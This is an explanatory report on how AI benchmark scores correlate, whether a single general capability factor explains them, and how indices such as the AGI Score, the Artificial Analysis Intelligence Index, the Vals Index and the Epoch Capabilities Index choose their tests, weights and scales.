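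Epoch AI compared a more varied set of 17 benchmarks using rank correlations, which depend only on the order in which two tests place the models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The small gap suggests that a model's overall level matters more than its strength in a particular subject. Even so, if scores follow a bell curve, two tests with a correlation of about 0.7 will rank two randomly chosen models in opposite orders roughly one time in four, and more often when the models are close in ability.

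Epoch AI's article *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component accounts for about half the variance and gives similar positive weights to all the benchmarks the article lists. The second is only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The article calls this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

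The first component is larger in newer data. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks and found that the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. But both papers took their scores from the company Artificial Analysis, so they only partly confirm each other.

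### Did reasoning models weaken the general factor?

Krakauer argues that the general factor has been shrinking. He collected published scores for 39 models and divided them into four periods. The figures below come from four tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models with all four scores | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
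| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer thinks AI companies all took the same approach, using larger models and more data, before they began to specialise.

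The 64% is very weak evidence for this because it comes from only four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models to remove any real relationship between the tests, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. He acknowledges that he has too little data for this period to run a statistical test. In the periods he could test, no second component was larger than chance would explain.

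He puts more weight on a comparison that adds a fifth test, of graduate-level science. On those five tests, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each period. He says the passage of time can't explain this, because models within a period came out only months apart. But the second period lasted thirteen months and the third about six. Scores on competition mathematics were rising by about 34 percentage points a year, so general progress probably inflated the second period's figure more than the third's.

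Krakauer also reports that, once he subtracts the general factor, models that are better at one thing tend to be worse at another, with an average correlation of −0.24 between the remainders. Most of this correlation comes from the subtraction itself. Subtracting a model's overall level from its five scores leaves remainders that add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. For five tests with equal weights and equal spread, this alone gives an average correlation of −0.25. The average is therefore not evidence that improving one skill weakens another, though individual correlations, such as the −0.80 between school arithmetic and graduate science, may still reflect real specialisation.

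Zhu's leaderboard data from July 2026 also count against a lasting decline. Their average rank correlation is 0.79, compared with an ordinary correlation of 0.43 in Krakauer's last period. The tests differ and the models are probably more varied, so the comparison doesn't directly refute a lasting decline, but it is what we'd expect if the 64% was mostly noise.

### One factor or eight?

Other researchers have found several skills in the same kind of data. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and identified eight skills, including understanding long documents, answering specialist questions and graduate-level reasoning. The same eight reappeared when the researchers left out 30% of the models.

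This is compatible with the studies that found one factor. Maimon and colleagues kept every factor that explained more variance than a single test does, and aimed to explain 85% of the total variance. Parallel analysis usually keeps fewer factors. The same factors can also be described in different ways that fit the data equally well. For example, we can describe a student's marks as a mathematics score and a language score, or as an overall level and the gap between the two subjects. Maimon and colleagues chose a description in which the skills are uncorrelated, which makes them easier to name but divides any general ability among them.

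Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures for AI abilities using the answers of more than 4,000 openly available models to individual questions. The best structure had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Given one right and one wrong answer that were not used to fit it, this structure assigned the right one a higher probability of being correct about 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a general factor alone. A structure with only the separate factors predicted answers about as well but explained less well why scores on different benchmarks correlate.

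Zhu tested whether extra factors improve predictions by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven, using either one factor or three. On the four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, using three factors instead of one reduced the squared error by 0.037, on a scale where guessing the average every time gives an error of about 1. This improvement is small but larger than chance would explain, and three factors also did better on the other eight benchmarks. However, the result depended on the prediction method, and one factor did better with methods based on decision trees. One number therefore seems to keep most of the information in these scores, but several numbers may work a little better for someone choosing a model for a particular job.

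### Later models are better at nearly everything

A strong correlation can come entirely from progress over time. Suppose that two companies each release a model in 2024 and another in 2026.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| A (2024) | 20 | 30 |
| B (2024) | 30 | 20 |
| C (2026) | 70 | 80 |
| D (2026) | 80 | 70 |

The correlation between mathematics and coding is 0.92 across all four models, even though within each year the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding. Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data, where one benchmark covers models from 2019 to 2025 and another covers only those released since December 2024.

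Researchers can estimate each test's trend over time and subtract it to see what is left. In Zhu's data, release date explains about half of the differences in the leading factor. Model size has a similar effect among openly available models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concludes that the dominant factor in such data appears to be largely a stand-in for size. The figures below for Kearns's data come from Zhu.

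| Study | What it removed | What it measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation between tests | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of the variance on five tests | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of the variance that tests have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% |

A general factor remains in all three cases, so the advantage of newer or larger models doesn't fully explain the pattern.

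Whether to remove the trend of newer models being better at nearly everything depends on the comparison. Removing it would discard most of what someone measuring progress since GPT-4 wants to know, but the trend is irrelevant to someone choosing between two models released this month. One number is therefore more informative about models released several years apart than about current rivals.

The samples also contain fewer independent models than their size suggests. Many of the models in Hardy and colleagues' data are modified or merged versions of a few originals, and Zhu counts the same model at different effort settings as separate cases. Related entries tend to have similar strengths, so a thousand of them provide much less evidence than a thousand independent models.

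Most models have no score on most benchmarks. Epoch AI correlated any two benchmarks that shared at least five models. With only five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. For its component analysis, Epoch AI included any model with at least eight scores and estimated the missing ones from the five most similar models. These estimates probably make the data look more orderly than they are, because an estimated score can't show that a model is unexpectedly weak on a benchmark.

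### Deep or contingent generality

Companies know which tests their models will face, and removing the trend doesn't correct for this. A company that prepares its models for mathematics, coding and science will produce models that are good at all three, even if practice in one subject does nothing for the others. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, a "deep" one and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, models have many independent abilities, and developers work on each one because customers want them all.

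Some AI systems have gained a single ability, while others have gained many together. AlphaGo became better at Go than any human but couldn't do anything else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word in ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores look roughly the same in the two worlds. Epoch AI regards its second component as slight evidence for the contingent one, though it acknowledges that the component is only borderline significant. Anthropic concentrated on coding and on models that carry out long tasks, and its models turned out to be good at those things without being exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries. But a company might spend this way even if skills transferred well, because direct practice could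 still be the quickest way to improve.

The difference affects what an index can predict. In the deep world, an index built from any broad set of tests would also predict how a model does at tasks nobody has tested. In the contingent world, it would predict performance only on the kinds of task that developers have worked on, and a hospital or a court could learn very little from a high score about how the model would do a job outside that range. Progress could still continue across the board in the contingent world, but developers would have to work on each kind of task to improve it.

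To tell the two apart, Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and hasn't leaked into training data, then checking how strongly its scores correlate with the general component. A strong correlation would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what models were trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

Haznitrama and colleagues' results provide a rough version of this test. They gave ten models a standard intelligence test made of picture puzzles, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. The scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 ordinary benchmarks. This is at most weak evidence for the contingent world, because with ten models at most, the 95% interval is at least as wide as −0.57 to 0.68, and a fairly strong relationship is still possible. The models also did worse with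 images than with text on all three of the study's tests, so the puzzles may have measured how well they process images. This kind of puzzle has also been public for decades, so it hardly meets the condition about training data.

A training experiment would be a more direct test. A developer could take two copies of a model, train one much further in mathematics, and compare the two on law, planning and spatial puzzles. If that copy improved on all of them, the result would favour the deep world, and the size of the improvements would show how far the skill transfers. Correlating published scores cannot replace this experiment, because the developers of those models have usually improved many things at once.

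### Did these studies include learning and discovery?

Nearly all the tests named in these studies measure what a model can already do. ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently a model learns, is not among Zhu's 12 benchmarks, and the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, after Krakauer's data end. Its scores would probably correlate positively with those on the other tests, but the best ARC-AGI-3 scores rose so quickly in 2026 that they would correlate with almost anything else that improved that year.

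A card-sorting game in Haznitrama and colleagues' study comes closest to measuring learning efficiency. A model must work out from feedback whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. The score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses the model needs to get five in a row right, so a model that takes ten guesses scores 0.5. Models' combined scores on this game, the picture puzzles and a search for tokens hidden in boxes correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on ordinary benchmarks. This suggests that some kinds of quick learning rise with general capability, although the figure comes from ten models and mixes learning with two other abilities.

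The nearest evidence on discovery concerns creativity. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models on creative tasks in six domains and found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. When the researchers removed the effect of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, the factor still accounted for 76.8%. Creative performance in different domains therefore seems to share something besides fluid reasoning. But the shared factor could still reflect other general strengths, such as broad knowledge or fluent writing, rather than creativity. A model can also produce original ideas without being able to identify which are true.

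Scores on open problems are still too low to show whether they correlate with scores on other tests. Only GPT-6 Astra solved any conjectures in the official run of FrontierMath Erdős, so any correlation between that test and another would depend entirely on Astra's score on the other test.

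## How do indices that average test scores choose their parts and weights?

If one number can describe most of the differences between models, the simplest way to compute it is to average each model's scores on several tests. Psychologists have done something similar with people for about a century. Builders of AI indices have borrowed some of that method, but they lack one of its main components.

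### How psychologists compute an IQ

The Wechsler scales are among the most widely used IQ tests. A psychologist gives someone several short subtests, such as defining words, repeating digits backwards and completing picture puzzles. The psychologist can't add the raw scores directly, because defining one more word isn't equivalent to remembering one more digit.

The publisher of an IQ test puts the subtests on a common scale by first giving them to a large sample of people chosen to represent the population, a step called norming. The publisher then converts the raw scores so that each age group averages 10 on every subtest, with a standard deviation of 3. (The standard deviation measures spread. On a bell curve, about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.) The psychologist adds up a person's converted scores and uses a table to convert the total into a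 full-scale IQ, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

Suppose an IQ test has seven subtests, with an average correlation of 0.5, and someone scores 13 on each. On each subtest, she did better than 84% of people. Her total is 91, where the average is 70 and the standard deviation is about 15.9, so she is 1.32 standard deviations above average and her IQ is about 120. This is higher than 91% of people, because fewer people do this well across all seven subtests than on any one of them.

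Norming gives all the subtests the same spread, so none of them dominates the total just because its scores vary more. It also makes IQ a measure of where someone stands among people of the same age, not of how much intelligence they have. Raw scores rose over much of the twentieth century, but publishers kept the average at 100 by norming their tests again.

AI models have no natural population for norming test scores. If a company released fifty weak models, it would raise every other model's normed score, even though none of those models had improved. Most AI indices therefore use the tests' own scales from 0 to 100%, and some define 100% by describing a human.

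### The AGI Score

Krakauer observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to research on human intelligence. The AGI Score is an exception. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and bases its list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which comes from a century of factor analysis of people's test scores.

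CHC theory has three levels. The general factor, g, is at the top. Broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, visual processing and short-term memory are in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction, are at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) starts from a list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the AGI Score, and explains that the score leaves out six physical or sensory ones. Hendrycks and colleagues turned the rest into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total.

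| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put made-up words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
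| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether "tref" rhymes with "gref" | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%.

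Each domain has its own internal weights. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction counts for 4 percentage points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) for 2 each, and planning and adaptation for 1 each. One theory-of-mind question describes a shopper who picks up a can of crisps with mould inside and asks whether she is likely to know about the mould. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game with an unstated rule. GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation.

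Some of the relative weights are odd. For example, moving a mouse pointer quickly is one of ten speed tests worth a point each, so it counts as much as planning. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

The AGI Score has no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, and anyone can grade a model by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for companies to train on the answers, and graders can replace a test that is no longer useful. But two graders may give the same model different scores, and a small difference between two models may be due only to who graded them.

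The human standard, a score of 100%, represents someone who has mastered everything on the list rather than the average of a sample of people, so many graduates would presumably fall short of it. The score also gives no credit beyond 100% in a domain, so a model that proved new theorems would score no higher in mathematics than GPT-5, which already has full marks.

### The zero for memory

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which covers remembering what a user said yesterday, the plot of a film shown last weekend or a procedure taught earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They warn that a system with a zero here could score 90% overall despite having a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten domain scores with the total.

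How much the zero lowers GPT-5's score depends on how the index divides memory. McGrew lists long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, but the AGI Score splits it into two domains, which together make up 20% of the total. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept it as one domain and weighted the resulting nine equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61%. More recent versions of CHC theory also separate storage from retrieval, so the split is defensible.

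The scores are also out of date. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the published figures. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expects GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5 when it runs in an agentic harness, especially on memory. A new score would depend on whether the grader lets a model pass the memory tests by consulting its own notes. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and search tools as workarounds that hide the lack of real memory. A grader who cares only about results might accept the notes, and that decision alone could raise the score by up to 10 points.

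### Does a theory of human abilities suit AI?

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) supports basing the domains on an existing theory, because nobody can then quietly drop a domain after seeing a system fail it. It adds that the theory doesn't settle how to adapt the tests to AI or how to weight them, so the people who make those choices should disclose them.

CHC theory describes how people differ from one another, and the abilities that vary separately in people may not vary separately in AI models. A test may also measure something different in models from what it measures in people. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes research in which language models' scores on human psychological tests failed to predict how the models ranked on matching practical tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. These results are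 weaker evidence against tests of ability, since a model can learn to give the approved answer to a question about attitudes more easily than it can learn to solve an unfamiliar puzzle. But someone still has to check that each test predicts what models do outside the test.

CHC theory has clearly been useful as a checklist of abilities to test. It led Hendrycks and colleagues to test memory storage, which ordinary benchmarks mostly leave out, and they found a large weakness there. There is much less reason to use the theory to set the weights.

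### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a much more up-to-date index that covers practical work as well as exam questions. In version 5.0.1, introduced in November 2026, each of the four categories counts for 25%, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight |
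|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Tasks from business projects lasting several weeks | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Office tasks across simulated business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work through a command line | 10% |
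| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research workflows set by experts | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions: 10% for accuracy, 5% for not making up answers | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 questions from a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam | 10% |

Most of these tests give a percentage, which goes straight into the average. AA-Briefcase gives an Elo rating, a number that rises when a model's work beats other models' work in head-to-head comparisons. To convert the rating to a scale from 0 to 1, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A lead of 200 Elo points becomes 0.1, which adds 1.5 points to the index at a weight of 15%. If Artificial Analysis had divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would have added 3 points, as if the weight were 30%, but the table of weights would still show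 15%.

Artificial Analysis replaces the tests in its index as they saturate. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* says that version 4.0 of the index, in January 2026, dropped three tests that leading models had almost mastered, including a mathematics competition on which GPT-5.2 scored 97%. By November, Artificial Analysis had dropped six of the ten tests in version 4.0 and had revised the other four or replaced them with later editions.

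Each change to an index's tests or weights means that its new scores can't be compared directly with its old ones. In early August, Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index with 63 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, the same model scored 51 on version 4.3, which had added harder tests and changed the weights. Claude Fable 5 similarly went from 60 on version 4.1 to 50 on version 4.3.

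GPT-5.2 led the index in January with 51 points, and Claude Opus 5 got the same score in September. Anyone who plotted both scores on one chart would conclude that AI had made no progress in eight months.

Artificial Analysis could make scores comparable across versions by running old models on the new tests, much as a publisher can give the same people an old IQ test and a new one. That is expensive, and companies withdraw old models. In early November, only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery (*AA Intelligence Index*) had a total on version 5.0. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress since 2023, stopped using the index for this reason and switched to Epoch AI's. The Artificial Analysis index is still useful for comparing current models, provided that their scores come from the same version.

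### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

The published shares are nominal weights. A component's effective weight is how much it contributes to differences between models' totals, which also depends on how widely its scores vary.

Suppose an index gives 50% each to a knowledge test and a coding test. Models' knowledge scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, their coding scores have one of 16, and the two are uncorrelated. The variance (the standard deviation squared) of the index is then

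0.5² × 4² + 0.5² × 16² = 4 + 64 = 68

Coding accounts for 64 of the 68, or 94%. Although the index uses equal weights, it mostly measures coding, and the knowledge test has little effect on it.

When components are correlated, the general formula for a component's share is

nominal weight × covariance of the component with the index ÷ variance of the index

where covariance measures how much two scores rise and fall together.

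Vals AI, another testing company, publishes the *Vals Index*, which averages models' scores on eight benchmarks in four fields and weights each field by its share of the American economy. The formula gives the following result for the 15 leading models in late November 2026.

| Field | Nominal weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 52% | 36% |
| Coding | 37% | 52% |
| Legal work | 8% | 5% |
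| Tax | 3% | 7% |

Finance and coding have nearly swapped weights. The leading models' finance scores all fall between about 66% and 73%, while their coding scores range from 60% to 78%, so coding affects their ranking more. These effective weights apply only to these 15 models, because a different set would have different spreads.

This is a fault if the weights are supposed to show how much each field should matter to the ranking. Vals AI could say that they are instead exchange rates, with one point of finance worth about 1.4 points of coding. The index would then be working properly, because models differ more in coding. But that defence requires a point to mean the same improvement on each test, and a test's difficulty affects how far its scores spread out.

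Dividing every component by its standard deviation, as IQ tests in effect do, removes the effect of unequal spread, though a component that rises and falls with the others still has more influence. But on a saturated test, the small gaps between the best models may be mostly noise, and dividing by the small standard deviation would magnify that noise until it counted for as much as a real difference in coding.

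### Where the weights come from

**Equal weights** look neutral and are easy to explain, which is probably why the AGI Score uses them and Artificial Analysis applies them to its four categories. The result still depends on where the category boundaries are drawn, as the split in long-term memory showed. In January, Artificial Analysis weighted four categories equally. In June it gave 34% of the weight to tests of models working as agents, and in October it returned to equal weights with a different set of four categories.

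**Expert judgement** sets most of the remaining weights, such as the 15% for AA-Briefcase and the 5% for GDP.pdf. In one formal version, a panel of experts divides 100 points among the components. Experts can use knowledge that no formula includes, such as which test is full of errors, but another panel might choose different weights, which could change the order of models with close scores. On version 4.3, for example, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53. Astra led by 59.1% to 52.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which counted for 10%. Raising that weight to 20% and reducing the weight of tests on which the two models scored the same would have put Astra ahead by 0.7 points.

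**Statistics** can replace the panel. Principal component analysis gives the most weight to tests that correlate with the others. This is sensible for summarising the scores, but it gives little weight to tests that measure something unusual. Long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider the main bottleneck, would have received no weight, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it and a component that never varies can't explain any differences.

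Another statistical approach gives more weight to precise measurements. In Vyas, in *LLM Benchmarks*, a personal composite of other people's indices, the weight of the Epoch Capabilities Index is

30% × (1 − width of the model's confidence interval ÷ range of scores)

If scores range over 40 points, a model with an interval 4 points wide gets a weight of 27%, and one with an interval 20 points wide gets 15%. This reduces the influence of imprecise estimates, but two models in the same ranking are then scored by different formulas. A model that does well on Epoch's index could lose points just because few people have tested it.

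An index can use **market prices** to set its weights instead of researchers' judgment. Vals AI bases its weights on official figures for each field's share of American GDP: about 8.0% for finance and insurance, 5.6% for the information sector, 1.2% for legal services, and 0.5% for accounting and tax preparation. Vals AI admits that this is "a vast oversimplification". The four fields cover only about 15% of the economy, so medicine, teaching and manufacturing get no weight. The information sector also includes broadcasters and telephone companies, whose output is a poor guide to the value of software work.

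Tests can also drop out of an index for reasons unrelated to prices. Law made up 8% of the Vals Index until May 2026, when Vals AI removed it because the legal benchmark had saturated, although legal work was still part of the economy. Vals AI brought it back in August with new tests, again at 8%. An older variant, the *Vals Multimodal Index*, gave education 8% and represented the sector with a single task, marking handwritten mathematics.

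Even with perfect coverage, GDP would measure the size of an industry, not how much AI would improve it. The weights could also become misleading over time. If AI made software much cheaper to produce, spending on software might fall, and the index would give coding less weight because AI had become good at it.

Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights the abilities in each profession's index by how often they appear in that field's real tasks. In finance and accounting, carrying out multi-step work counts for 30% and business knowledge for 25%. These weights suit a buyer in that field better than weights based on GDP share, but frequency isn't the same as importance. An accountant may detect fraud far less often than they write emails, even though detecting fraud may matter more.

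Weighting by price or task frequency makes sense for someone deciding where to use AI. For someone asking how close AI is to matching an educated adult, equal weights across a broad list of abilities are easier to defend, since remembering what happened yesterday isn't less important just because nobody pays for it separately.

### Which indices include learning and discovery?

Weights matter only for abilities that are in the index at all. The table shows where each index covers reasoning, learning efficiency and discovery.

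| Index | Reasoning | Learning efficiency | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale IQ | Picture puzzles and similar subtests | Not directly | None |
| AGI Score | On-the-spot reasoning (10%), mathematics (10%) | Partly: card sorting (1%), memory storage (10%) | None |
| Artificial Analysis 5.0.1 | HLE-Diamond (10%), CritPt v2 (10%) | None | Research skills only: Terminal-Bench-Science (15%) |
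| Vals Index | Only within professional tasks | None | None |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks, including FrontierMath | No separate component | No separate component |

These indices test reasoning throughout, but learning and discovery are almost absent. The AGI Score comes closest to testing learning, but its memory tests check whether a model retains what it was told, not how much experience it needed to learn it. Terminal-Bench-Science comes closest to testing discovery. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, it has 70 expert-written research workflows that a set of tests can check, so somebody already knows what a good result looks like.

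An index could easily add tests of the missing abilities, but two tests with the same nominal weight can affect the result very differently. On the existing tests in version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's index, GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 53 to 47. If those tests had been scaled down to three-quarters of the index to make room for ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning efficiency, they would have contributed 4.5 points to Astra's lead. ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8% in the Standard harness, would have contributed another 13.7. If the remaining quarter had instead gone to FrontierMath Erdős, which tests discovery, Astra's two solved conjectures out of 68 would have added only 0.7 points.

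## How does the Epoch Capabilities Index put models on one scale, and what do its units mean?

An average of benchmark scores can only compare models tested on the same benchmarks, which is why scores on each new version of the Artificial Analysis index can't be compared with scores on the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by estimating how hard each benchmark is, a method that comes from educational testing. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 can then have comparable scores even if they have no benchmark in common.

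### Item response theory

Suppose one student gets 80% on an easy exam and another gets 60% on a hard one. We can't tell who is better, because the percentages depend on the questions as well as on the students. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together. In the simplest of them,

chance of a correct answer = σ(ability − difficulty)

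Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One extra unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two extra units raise it to 88%. Chess ratings use the same kind of curve, with an opponent in place of the question.

In this simple model, an extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 on every question. Real questions differ in how sharply they separate strong students from weak ones, so a common extension gives each question a slope:

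chance of a correct answer = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Suppose an essay question has difficulty 0 and slope 0.5, and an algebra question has difficulty 0.5 and slope 2. A weak student with ability −2 has a 27% chance of answering the essay question correctly and a less than 1% chance on the algebra question. A strong student with ability 2 has a 73% chance on the essay question and a 95% chance on the algebra question. Which question is harder therefore depends on the student, and a unit of ability doesn't have the same effect on every question.

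### Stitching two benchmarks together

Epoch AI treats a whole benchmark as if it were a single question, and uses the percentage score in place of the chance of a correct answer. The formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A steep slope means that the benchmark's problems are all about equally hard, so models go from failing most of them to solving most of them over a narrow range of capability.

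Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at medium effort as scoring 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 25% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1, to keep the arithmetic simple. Since σ(1.9) is 87% and σ(−1.1) is 25%, GPT-5 is 1.9 units above the competition problems and 1.1 units below FrontierMath. FrontierMath is therefore 3 units harder.

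The same list has a score of 66% for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 on the competition problems, but no score for it on FrontierMath. That score puts the model about 0.7 units above the competition problems and so about 2.3 units below FrontierMath, on which we would expect it to score about 9%. We can place DeepSeek-R1 relative to both benchmarks from one score because GPT-5's two results link them.

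Other models' results are less consistent. At high effort, o3-mini scored 77% on the competition problems, which puts it 0.7 units below GPT-5, and 11% on FrontierMath, which puts it 1.0 below. FrontierMath might have a steeper slope than the competition problems, or o3-mini might be unusually weak at it. Two models aren't enough to tell which, so Epoch AI uses many more.

### Fitting the model and choosing the numbers

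The paper uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Every model has scores on at least four benchmarks. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. This usually takes a few seconds.

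Benchmarks have unequal influence, although nobody sets their weights by hand. A score near the top or bottom of the curve gives little information about capability, because even a large change in capability there barely changes the predicted score. If two benchmarks have the same slope, a score of 50% gets roughly a hundred times the weight of a score of 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra's result on FrontierMath Tier 4. Doubling a benchmark's slope makes its weight about four times as large at the same score.

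The weights therefore differ from model to model. GPT-4's score depends mostly on benchmarks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it, while Claude Opus 5's depends mostly on much harder ones. This lets a single scale cover many years of models, but the mix of skills it measures can change over that time.

Treating each benchmark as one question also means that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight without adding any information. Fitting the individual questions would avoid this, but only overall scores have been published for many benchmarks.

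The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because only the difference between capability and difficulty matters. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Somebody therefore has to choose the zero and unit, as Celsius did for temperature. The paper does this by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

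For the public index, Epoch AI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two models are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, so one of those units equals about 24 index points. The index has no maximum, and its zero is arbitrary, so GPT-5's higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The current scores

The public index now draws on 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch AI says the index is its own independent product. The scores below come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, two days before GPT-6 Astra's release.

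| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 148.0 to 152.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3 to 156.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
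| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Epoch AI calculates the intervals by drawing random samples from the observed scores and refitting its statistical model to each one. The top four models are within 1.4 points of each other, while their intervals are about 6 points wide, so the index can't reliably show which of them is best. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, 1.4 points is about five weeks of progress. The intervals leave out any error from the choice of benchmarks, since every sample draws on the same ones.

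Any model's score, except the two that are fixed, can change even if nobody tests the model again, because each new result changes the whole fit. Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points in an earlier dataset from Epoch AI and 153.1 in September's.

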